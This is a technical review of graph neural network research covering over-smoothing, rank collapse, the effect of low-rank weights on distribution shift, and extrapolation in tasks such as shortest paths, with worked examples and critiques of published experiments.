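The usual measure of over-smoothing is the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared differences between neighbours:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ/uᵢ − hⱼ/uⱼ‖², summed over the edges between nodes i and j

Here hᵢ is the representation of node i and u is the dominant pattern. For plain averaging, every uᵢ is 1. The energy is zero when the representations follow the dominant pattern exactly, but it also depends on their size.

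On the path, the starting values 1, 0 and 0 have an energy of 1, which falls to about 0.0000005 after ten layers of averaging. If each layer also doubles all the values, the nodes end at about 293.1, 292.6 and 292.1, and the energy is 0.5. Relative to their size, the values are as close together as they are without doubling, but the energy has fallen only by half. Roth and Liebig found the same dependence on scale in three untrained graph networks on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. The energy went to zero along with the size of the representations, and doubling the random weights kept both from going to zero.

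Earlier work had concluded from such energies that large weights can prevent over-smoothing. Oono and Suzuki, for example, showed that a layer multiplies the distance from the dominant pattern by at most λ₂ times the largest singular value of W. In the doubling example that product is 1, so the bound does not force the distance to shrink. But the part the nodes share grows about a thousandfold, so the differences between nodes become negligible by comparison.

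Zhang and colleagues compared these measures in trained GCNs and graph attention networks (GATs), which learn how much weight to give each neighbour. The networks had 32 hidden units per layer and eight different depths, from 2 to 24 layers, and each result averages ten networks. On seven datasets, they correlated test accuracy with the logarithm of each measure at the last hidden layer. The table gives the average correlations.

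| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.91 |
| Stable rank | 0.84 |
| Dirichlet energy | −0.72 |
| Dirichlet energy relative to squared size | 0.40 |
| Cosine distance between neighbours | 0.16 |

Zhang and colleagues call stable rank "numerical rank" and use "stable rank" for a different quantity. Dirichlet energy mostly rose as accuracy fell, so its correlation with accuracy has the wrong sign, though it isn't weak. A 24-layer GCN kept only 27% of a two-layer GCN's accuracy on Cora, but 86% on a dataset of Amazon ratings.

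These correlations show that effective rank is a better warning sign, but they are weaker evidence that low rank causes the errors. Only depth varied within each comparison, so anything else that worsens steadily with depth would also correlate with accuracy. Depth also lowers rank in networks without a graph, so part of the drop in rank may come from multiplying many weight matrices. Training networks of the same shape with the edges removed would help separate this effect from that of message passing.

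The correlation also disappears when accuracy doesn't fall with depth. With residual connections that feed the input features into every layer, the 24-layer networks were as accurate as the two-layer ones, and the correlation with effective rank was −0.25 for one activation function and −0.54 for another. A falling rank may therefore be informative only in designs that lose accuracy as layers are added.

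### Trained and random weights

If averaging causes much of the collapse, networks with untrained weights should show it too, and suitable random weights might reduce it. In *On the Effectiveness of Random Weights in Graph Neural Networks*, Bui, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned matrices in message-passing layers with random diagonal ones, which rescale each feature without mixing them. They drew new diagonal entries between 0 and 1 on every pass through the network and trained only an initial embedding and the final classifier. The table gives their results for GCNs on two large graphs, one of proteins and one of products.

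| Weights in the message-passing layers | Proteins, AUC (%) | Products, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 77.3 | 75.9 |
| Random diagonal, redrawn each pass | 77.0 | 75.6 |
| Random diagonal, fixed | 76.8 | 74.9 |
| Random full matrix, redrawn each pass | 70.5 | 26.1 |
| Random full matrix, fixed | 73.7 | 27.7 |
| No message-passing layers after the embedding | 71.1 | 72.8 |

Random diagonal weights performed almost as well as trained ones, so the network's message-passing layers needed little training on these tasks. Bui and colleagues also report that the node representations had higher rank with random diagonal weights than with trained weights.

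This doesn't show that training lowers rank, because the trained matrices are not diagonal. Comparing them with the same matrices before training would show whether it does. Random full matrices are a poor stand-in for the untrained ones, at least as Bui and colleagues analyse them, because their entries are all positive. Bui and colleagues conclude that the expected rank after such a layer is one, since every entry is 0.5 in expectation and a matrix with equal entries has rank one. But the rank of the expected matrix can differ from the expected rank, and a matrix of random entries almost surely has full rank. Its stable rank is low, however, at about 4/3 for a large matrix, compared with about a quarter of the width if the entries were centred on zero. The positive entries could therefore explain much of the poor performance of the full matrices.

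The analysis also omits the neighbourhood averaging, and the citation-network experiments used residual connections, so the high rank of the diagonal networks can't be attributed to the diagonal weights alone.

### Keeping rank high

Roth and Liebig propose giving each layer at least two aggregations with separate weights:

H′ = W₁HA₁ + W₂HA₂

A graph network layer is called a sum of Kronecker products if it takes that form when all the node representations are stacked into a single vector. In such a layer, different features can amplify different patterns.

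A residual connection is a simple case, in which one aggregation is the identity. If a feature has weight w, the layer H + WHA multiplies its component along a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 + wλ. On the path, two features could have these factors:

| Feature weight | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | (3, −4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.17 |

The first feature amplifies the constant pattern and the second amplifies (3, −4, 3) by the same factor. The two components can therefore stay similar in size at any depth, which keeps the rank near 2. Any trace of the constant pattern in the second feature vanishes, whereas in the earlier example it grew. The general message-passing layer described by Jegelka, φ(W₁H + W₂HA), also has two terms of this kind. Whether the collapse theorem applies therefore depends on whether a design has separate weights for a node's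 own representation.

Adding terms isn't enough if they all favour the same pattern. Standard attention has several "heads", each with its own aggregation, but in every head the weights on a node's neighbours add up to 1, so each head preserves the constant pattern.

In Roth and Liebig's experiments, networks with eight ReLU layers and a width of 32 were trained to fit the labels of every node in nine datasets. Networks with two unrestricted aggregations fitted the labels almost perfectly within 250 training steps. Those with one aggregation, or with two attention-style ones, took much longer and were less stable, and widening the single-aggregation networks didn't help. The networks with two unrestricted aggregations still fitted easily at 32 layers. Since these tests measured only how well the networks fitted their training labels, they don't show that higher rank improves predictions on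 new nodes.

Roth's dissertation addresses the two causes separately. It assigns the edges to several relation types, each with its own weights, to prevent all features from amplifying the same patterns. To prevent one pattern from dominating as layers are added, it borrows from personalised PageRank, a ranking algorithm that keeps returning to its starting point. In a simple linear version, each layer combines 90% of the neighbourhood average with 10% of the initial features. On the path, the three patterns settle at 1, 0.18 and 0.09 times their initial size. With one starting feature per node, the effective rank is still 1.9 after infinitely many layers.

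Karol stops averaging from acting directly on the representations. Each node averages its neighbours' representations and transforms the result with an orthogonal matrix, but uses only the direction u of the outcome. It then flips the part of its own representation h that lies along u:

h − 2(u · h)u

This reflection and the sorting step that serves as the nonlinearity both preserve the length of h. Averaging can therefore no longer shrink a representation, and Karol proves that two nodes can become identical only if they start with equal lengths. This result doesn't rule out low rank, because the representations (1, 0) and (2, 0) have different lengths but form a matrix of rank one.

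### Does collapse explain the lost accuracy?

Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) argue in *Position: Don't be Afraid of Over-Smoothing And Over-Squashing* that over-smoothing matters less in practice than researchers assume. In their view, accuracy often falls because deeper networks draw on distant nodes that contain little information about the label. They compared a plain GCN with designs meant to prevent over-smoothing, including GCNII, which feeds the initial representation back in at every layer. The table gives some of the resulting accuracies in percent.

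| Dataset and network | 2 layers | 8 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 77.1 | 36.0 | 31.9 |
| Cora, GCNII | 76.3 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 75.5 | 73.5 | 18.1 |
| CiteSeer, GCNII | 76.0 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| PubMed, GCN | 87.7 | 83.0 | 40.5 |
| PubMed, GCNII | 88.3 | 88.4 | 88.6 |

GCNII avoids the collapse in accuracy, but going from two layers to 64 improves its accuracy by at most 1.6 points on these datasets. This supports the claim that two layers are enough in practice for these tasks. Depth helped more on the Roman-Empire dataset, where GCNII's accuracy rose from 56.9% at two layers to 65.1% at four, then fell to 58.0% at 64.

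The results support the proposed cause less well. A 64-layer GCN and a 64-layer GCNII draw on the same set of nodes, so uninformative nodes alone can't explain why only the GCN fails. These nodes may still contribute to the failure because the plain GCN, unlike GCNII, can't give distant nodes little weight.

Kormann and colleagues also report that accuracy and over-smoothing are mostly uncorrelated, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. But the measures Kormann and colleagues review compare distances or angles between nodes, and Zhang and colleagues also found such measures unreliable. Both papers could be right if these measures predict accuracy poorly and rank predicts it better.

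Failed training is another possible cause. Kormann and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Keriven that once the last layer of a deep graph network has trained, the gradients vanish at every layer and learning stops. Rank and accuracy would then both fall without either causing the other, much as in the deep plain networks that Everett studied.

High rank doesn't guarantee accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give the example of random features with random labels, where the features have high effective rank but there is no pattern to learn. Some averaging is useful because it removes noise among nodes of the same class. A network that makes predictions about a whole graph may not need to distinguish the nodes. If every atom in a molecule ends with the same representation, the readout can still use it to classify the molecule.

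### From node representations to weights

The representations on the path collapsed even though every weight matrix was the identity, so low-rank node representations aren't evidence of low-rank weights. High-rank representations do require high-rank weights in a linear GCN, but a nonlinearity or residual connections remove that requirement.

Collapse could still lower the rank of the weights during training. The gradient for W is a matrix of errors multiplied by the transpose of the averaged representations HA, so its rank can't exceed that of HA. When training with weight decay converges, the weights are a multiple of the gradient, as in the clustering argument of Zangrando and colleagues. If HA had rank one, W would therefore have rank at most one. If HA is only close to rank one, the constraint is looser, because its weak directions can still contribute to the gradient if the errors align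 with them.

Here H must include every node in the training set. With a single large graph, such as a citation network, H is the same matrix whose rank collapses. But a network that classifies molecules trains on thousands of separate graphs. Each molecule's nodes may collapse to a single vector while the vectors of different molecules point in many directions. The representations then have rank one within each graph but high rank across the dataset, so the gradient need not be low-rank.

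## Whether graph networks respond to shift in the same way

A graph network can have low-rank node representations without having low-rank weights, so the low-rank account of distribution shift needs evidence about the weights. Qiu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence so far. They trained graph classifiers in the ordinary way, measured how strongly the networks responded to shifted graphs, and plotted the singular values of the weights.

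### Weaker signals on shifted graphs

The main network is a graph isomorphism network (GIN). In each layer, a node adds its neighbours' representations to its own and passes the sum through a small network with two weight matrices. The three layers therefore have six matrices in total. A readout then combines the node representations into one representation of the graph.

Two of the datasets are Motif and SST2. Each graph in Motif consists of a larger base graph joined to one of three small patterns, called motifs, and the label is the motif. One version of the test set has new kinds of base graph (Motif-basis), and another has graphs of different sizes from those in training (Motif-size). SST2 represents sentences as syntax trees labelled by sentiment, and its training and test sentences differ in length.

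On all three shifts, the average activation and the norm (length) of the representation were lower on the shifted test set than on the training set. Qiu and colleagues then took a network trained without shift, froze it, and rewired its input graphs. They deleted a share of the edges at random and added the same number elsewhere, so the numbers of nodes and edges didn't change. The norm and the accuracy fell as they rewired more edges.

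The trained weight matrices had a few large singular values, and the rest were relatively small or near zero. A GCN showed the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues explain the falling norms by the poor alignment of shifted inputs with the few strong directions of the weights, as Kang and colleagues did for images and text.

### What the measurements leave open

A plot of sorted singular values slopes down to near zero even for a random matrix. In a large square Gaussian matrix, only about 39% of the singular values exceed half the largest one, and about 13% are below a tenth of it. Qiu and colleagues don't plot the weights before training or report an effective or stable rank, so we can't tell how much of the slope training produced. Training also can't raise the rank of a first-layer matrix above the number of input features per node.

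The two datasets used for the spectra have only three and two classes. With so few classes, the argument of Zangrando and colleagues already implies weights of very low rank if representations cluster by class and training uses weight decay. A dataset with many classes would be a harder test.

The comparison of norms mixes the effect of distribution shift with the effect of training, because the familiar graphs were the network's training graphs. A network may respond more strongly to graphs it has fitted than to new graphs from the same distribution. The rewiring experiment is better in this respect because it compares graphs with altered versions of themselves.

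Qiu and colleagues didn't measure how much of a representation lies along the leading singular directions, and they didn't vary the rank of the weights. So although the low rank and the falling norms occur in the same networks, the experiments don't show that they are connected.

They also write that predictions from unstable features default to a constant, but they don't compare any predictions with the optimal constant solution (OCS), and one of their plots suggests otherwise. When they trained a version of their method on Motif-basis, the test loss rose while the training loss fell. If the three motifs are equally common, the OCS gives each a probability of one third, and its loss is ln 3, or about 1.1. The test loss would move toward 1.1 if the predictions approached the OCS, but the plot's axis runs to 6, which suggests that the network made confident mistakes on at least some graphs.

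### How rewiring can shrink norms by itself

The label in Motif is a pattern of edges, and rewiring can destroy that pattern. No classifier can then recover the label, so the fall in accuracy is weak evidence of how the network handles unfamiliar inputs.

The fall in norms may have causes other than low-rank weights. Suppose a node has four neighbours with the same representation, a vector of length 1, so their sum has length 4. If rewiring replaces them with four neighbours whose representations also have length 1 but are perpendicular to each other, the sum has length 2, and the average falls from length 1 to 0.5. In graphs where neighbours tend to be alike, rewiring can therefore reduce the norm even if every weight matrix is the identity.

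The number of neighbours per node matters too. Suppose every node starts with the value 1, each of two layers replaces a node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values, and the readout adds up all the values. The output is then the sum, over all nodes, of the squared number of neighbours. The table compares two graphs of 11 nodes with random graphs that have the same number of edges.

| Original graph | Edges | Result for the original | Average result after complete rewiring |
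|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with one node joined to all the others | 10 | 110 | 50 |
| Ring | 11 | 44 | 59 |

Rewiring lowers the result for the star because it breaks up the hub, and raises it for the ring because it gives some nodes more neighbours. This example has no learned weights, so the whole change comes from the aggregation.

A simple control would be to rewire the input graphs of an untrained network, or of one with orthogonal weight matrices. If the norm fell by as much in either network, low-rank weights would not be needed to explain the drop.

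Graph methods differ in how much accuracy they lose when edges are removed. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, tested twelve methods on graphs whose nodes come with text, such as papers in a citation network. When they deleted half the edges, two methods that use only the edges lost 9.63 and 9.84 points of accuracy on average. Many graph neural networks, which also use the text, stayed comparatively stable.

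This is consistent with the result on norms, because Guo and colleagues measured accuracy, and shrinking all the class scores by the same factor leaves the top class unchanged. But it shows that the fall in accuracy under rewiring may occur only in tasks where the edges contain most of the information about the label.

### Selecting subgraphs by their norm

Qiu and colleagues use the norm as a training signal. In their method, an extractor network scores every edge and keeps the top half, and a predictor network classifies the graph from the edges that remain. The extractor is meant to keep the part of the graph that causes the label, such as the motif or the active group of a molecule, and drop the part that is only correlated with it.

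The predictor trains on the ordinary classification loss. The extractor minimises

classification loss − 0.1 · ln ‖h‖ + 0.01 · C

where h is the predictor's representation of the selected subgraph and C is a term that pushes edge scores toward 0 or 1. Doubling the norm lowers this loss by about 0.07. The extractor therefore prefers subgraphs that produce a strong response, as long as they still predict the label.

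The method is based on the idea that the causal part varies least between environments, so the network should respond to it most strongly. Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that the causal subgraph shifts less than any other subgraph, assuming that environments change the non-causal part more. Even with that assumption, an empty subgraph has no shift. For subgraphs that omit part of the cause, the proof measures the shift in the subgraph and label together, which isn't the quantity in the theorem. So a small shift alone can't identify the cause, and the method also needs the classification loss.

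The norm is also a limited guide because the extractor has access to it only on training graphs. If a spurious feature predicts the label in every training environment, the predictor will probably respond to it strongly. Selecting for a large norm would then favour the spurious feature, much as Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the simple coordinate.

The method had the best reported result on all but two of the benchmark shifts. Qiu and colleagues also removed parts of it to see what each contributed. The figures are accuracies in percent, except those for EC50, a drug-binding dataset, which are AUC. CMNIST contains coloured digits in graph form, and Twitter contains short texts.

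| Training method | Motif | CMNIST | Twitter | EC50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.46 | 27.82 | 57.04 | 67.39 |
| Ordinary training plus norm term | 53.25 | 27.34 | 57.69 | 67.48 |
| Extractor without norm term | 76.12 | 49.64 | 58.43 | 76.64 |
| Extractor without classification loss | 66.58 | 48.32 | 57.47 | 69.02 |
| Full method | 77.83 | 55.32 | 59.64 | 80.54 |

Adding the norm term raises the extractor's score by 1.2 to 5.7 points. That is 7% of the full method's gain over ordinary training on Motif, 21% on CMNIST, 47% on Twitter and 30% on EC50. Adding the norm term to an ordinary network changes almost nothing, which makes sense because a network can enlarge its representations without changing which features it uses.

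Qiu and colleagues label the Motif column Motif-basis, but its figure for ordinary training matches their main result for Motif-size, and its figure for the full method matches neither version.

The fourth row of the table is better evidence for the norm. In that row, the extractor has no direct access to the labels and selects edges using only the norm and the term C, yet the results beat ordinary training on all four datasets. A comparison with an extractor that drops half the edges at random would show how much of this gain comes from the selection.

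Motif also has known correct edges. On Motif-basis, adding the norm term raised the share of selected edges that were correct from 69.1% to 73.8%, and the share of correct edges that the extractor found from 40.0% to 44.4%. The norm therefore seems to contain some information about which edges matter. The cause is unclear, since a network could respond more strongly to the motif for reasons unrelated to the rank of its weights.

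### Larger graphs can produce larger representations

Image classifiers usually resize their inputs to a standard format, but graphs vary in size. If the readout sums the node representations, an input made of two disconnected copies of a graph has exactly twice the representation of one copy, whatever the rank of the weights. In a two-class classifier without a bias, the score doubles too, and an increase from 2 to 4 raises the confidence from 88% to 98%. A shift to larger graphs can therefore move predictions away from the OCS. A readout that averages the node representations would give the same result for one copy and for two.

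Qiu and colleagues report lower norms on Motif-size, but they don't specify whether their readout sums or averages over nodes. If it sums and the test graphs are larger, the response per node must have fallen enough to outweigh the extra nodes, which would be good evidence of a weaker signal. If it sums and the test graphs are smaller, the norm could fall simply because there are fewer nodes. If it averages, graph size has no direct effect on the norm, so the experiment doesn't test the argument about sums.

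Summing over neighbours has a similar effect inside each layer. A node with twice as many identical neighbours receives a message vector twice as long, so a GIN's response can also grow when a shift makes graphs denser.

### Using edges that don't matter

*Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks where the label depends only on the nodes' features. A network with separate weights for a node and its neighbours can ignore the edges by setting the neighbour weights to zero. In the paper's synthetic task, the edges were random and contained no information about the label, but the same network reached 94.5% accuracy with them and 97.5% without them.

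They explain this with a linear network that has one layer and a summed readout. Its output is

w₁ · Σ xᵢ + w₂ · Σ dᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the feature vector of node i and dᵢ is its number of neighbours. Suppose every training graph is regular, meaning that all nodes have the same number of neighbours, and take that number to be 5. The output is then (w₁ + 5w₂) · Σ xᵢ, so the network can classify the graphs with w₁ alone, with w₂ alone or with a mixture.

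As with other homogeneous networks, gradient descent on separable data favours the solution with the smallest weights. Suppose w₁ + 5w₂ must equal a given vector of length 1. Using w₁ alone requires a squared weight of 1, while setting w₂ = 5w₁ requires a total of only 1/26, or about 0.04. The trained network therefore relies mostly on the neighbours, even though ignoring them would be simpler in the ordinary sense.

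The solution gives each node a weight proportional to 1 + 5dᵢ, where dᵢ is the node's number of neighbours. This doesn't matter as long as the graphs stay regular, because all nodes in a graph then have the same weight. In a star of 20 nodes, the centre has 19 neighbours and a weight of 96, while each outer node has a weight of 6. If the centre's features differ from those of the other nodes, the network can misclassify the graph. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that for some pairs of graph distributions, the error after the shift is at least 25% even with unlimited training data.

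They tested a network trained on graphs with 5 neighbours per node:

| Test graphs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regular, 10 or 15 neighbours | 100% |
| Random edges, at three densities | 100% |
| A few highly connected nodes, sparse | 98.0% |
| A few highly connected nodes, dense | 93.2% |
| Stars | 75.9% |

In the linear model, w₁ and w₂ point in the same direction, so they form a matrix of rank one. When the number of neighbours rises from 5 to 15, the weight of every node increases from 26 to 76. The output therefore becomes about 2.9 times as large instead of weakening, and the classification stays correct. Here low rank leads to a stronger signal on shifted graphs, because adding edges enlarges the input along the direction the network uses.

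The effect also appears in real data. On Enzymes, a dataset of proteins, a standard graph network reached 58.2% accuracy, while a model that ignores the edges reached 64.2%. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also added edges, marked as artificial, between nodes with few neighbours to make the number of neighbours more even across nodes. This improved accuracy for every model and dataset they tried, and raised the graph network's on Enzymes to 61.0%.

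### When graph networks extrapolate correctly

Some graph networks give the right answer far outside their training data, so their outputs do not drift to a constant. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines when this happens. It starts from the behaviour of plain ReLU networks, which become almost linear along rays from the origin soon after the inputs leave the training data. A plain ReLU network can therefore extrapolate a linear function, provided that the training inputs cover every direction, but it cannot extrapolate most nonlinear functions.

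A graph network connects plain networks of this kind with fixed operations, such as sums or minimums. Xu and colleagues argue that a graph network can extrapolate if the fixed operations perform the task's nonlinear steps, so that the plain networks only need to learn linear functions.

Their main example is finding the shortest path from a source to every node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates each node's distance by the rule

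new distance of u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance of v + length of the edge from v to u)

If a layer takes the minimum over neighbours, its learned part only has to add two numbers. A layer that sums over neighbours must compute the minimum indirectly. For candidate distances of 3 and 5, it could use −ln(e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), which is about 2.87. Its learned parts would then have to approximate an exponential and a logarithm, but outside the training range they continue as straight lines.

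Results on new graph sizes, structures and edge lengths were consistent with this. Networks that used minimums extrapolated well, unlike those with a summed readout, although the choice mattered much less within the training distribution. Supplying the nonlinear part of the force law as an input feature also improved extrapolation in an experiment on predicting the motion of bodies under gravity.

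Extrapolation also depends on the training graphs. For the task of finding the largest number of neighbours any node has, Xu and colleagues prove that a network with a maximum in its readout extrapolates if the training graphs are varied enough. A training set of regular graphs in which every node has 4 neighbours, for example, does not meet this condition. Regular graphs are therefore poor training data when the network should count edges, although they are good training data when it should ignore them.

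Xu and colleagues' proofs assume infinitely wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. Training therefore does little to lower the rank of the weights, so the proofs don't address the effect of low-rank weights. A later result on shortest paths comes closer to addressing it.

In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) train networks that use minimums, with a penalty on the number of non-zero parameters. The training set is a few very small graphs, mostly paths. They prove that a network whose penalised loss is close enough to the lowest possible value computes the Bellman–Ford updates almost exactly on graphs of any size.

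Under the theorem, each predicted distance has a relative error of at most Mε, where M is the number of training nodes that the source can reach and ε is the gap between the loss and its minimum. The theorem requires ε to be smaller than the penalty's strength, which must be below a limit. For two graph layers, two Bellman–Ford steps and learned parts with two layers each, these conditions keep the error bound below 5%.

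The proof works by counting non-zero weights. The training graphs are chosen so that fitting them requires a certain number of these weights, and the Bellman–Ford solution uses exactly that number. A network at the minimum therefore has no non-zero weights left to compute anything else. Each of its learned parts passes on a single number at every step, so every weight matrix has rank at most one.

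The number of non-zero parameters is hard to minimise by gradient descent, so Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values in their experiments. The next table gives the test error, a measure of relative error in the distances, on much larger random graphs. They applied the two-step network three times to get six steps.

| Steps and training | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
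|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, with penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Two steps, without penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Six steps, with penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |
| Six steps, without penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |

The ideal network extrapolates correctly to graphs of any size, even though its weights have rank one, the lowest rank that still lets it compute anything. Larger distances and edge lengths increase the input along the one direction that the weights respond to, so the signal does not weaken. Low-rank weights therefore do not by themselves make predictions drift to a constant.

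This example is unusual because the architecture matches a known algorithm and the labels contain no noise. A network that classifies molecules has no such algorithm to recover. Its few strong directions could easily fail to capture what is new about a molecule from a shifted distribution, as Kang and colleagues' account requires.

### Extreme drift in node features

A network can make large errors even when its outputs revert to a constant. In *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) moved the features of a graph's nodes far from their training values and saw the squared error rise at least 48-fold.

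Yan and colleagues tested small and large versions of a GCN and a GAT on synthetic data, with ten runs each. Each node has six features, which follow a standard normal distribution in training. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise, with weights between 1 and 2. Edges join each node to the five nodes with the most similar features. The networks trained on 500 nodes, then made predictions for 200 nodes whose features had a different spread and a mean about five standard deviations from the training mean.

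| Network | Error without shift | Error with shift | Increase | Correlation without shift | Correlation with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GCN | 2.77 | 691 | 249-fold | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Large GCN | 3.45 | 457 | 133-fold | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Small GAT | 2.54 | 805 | 316-fold | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Large GAT | 3.42 | 165 | 48-fold | 0.80 | 0.21 |

The labels average about zero in training, so the OCS for squared error is to predict zero for every node. Without shift, its error would be about 14, the variance of the labels. Its error after the shift depends on how the offset applies. If each of the six features rises by 5, the average label rises to about 45 and the error to about 2,050. If the feature vector moves by a total distance of 5, spread equally over the features, the average label rises to about 18 and the error to about 350. The change in spread would alter both errors slightly.

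If the large GAT reverted completely, its error would therefore rise from the ordinary 3.42 by a factor of roughly 100 or 600. A 48-fold rise is well below either figure, so it is consistent with reversion. Because the correct answers changed so much, a prediction that did not change would have a large error.

The errors still don't match complete reversion. If every feature rose by 5, all four networks did much better than the constant, so their predictions must have partly followed the shift. If the total distance was 5, the large GAT still did better than the constant, but the other three did worse. These estimates assume that all the offsets are positive. Offsets with mixed signs would partly cancel in the label and make the constant's error smaller.

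The averages are also unstable. For the small GCN, the standard deviation across runs was 759, larger than the average error of 691, so a few very bad runs may account for much of that average.

The target is a linear function and the training features cover every direction, which is the favourable case in Xu and colleagues' theory of plain networks. But that theory assumes infinite width and enough training data, while these networks were trained on 500 nodes with a penalty on large weights, and their layers mix each node with its neighbours.

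The fall in correlation doesn't show whether the network reverted to the OCS, because correlation ignores the scale of the predictions. It would be low if the predictions barely varied around a constant, and also if they varied widely in the wrong directions. The average and spread of the predictions would distinguish these cases, since a network that had reverted to the OCS would predict a value near zero for almost every shifted node.
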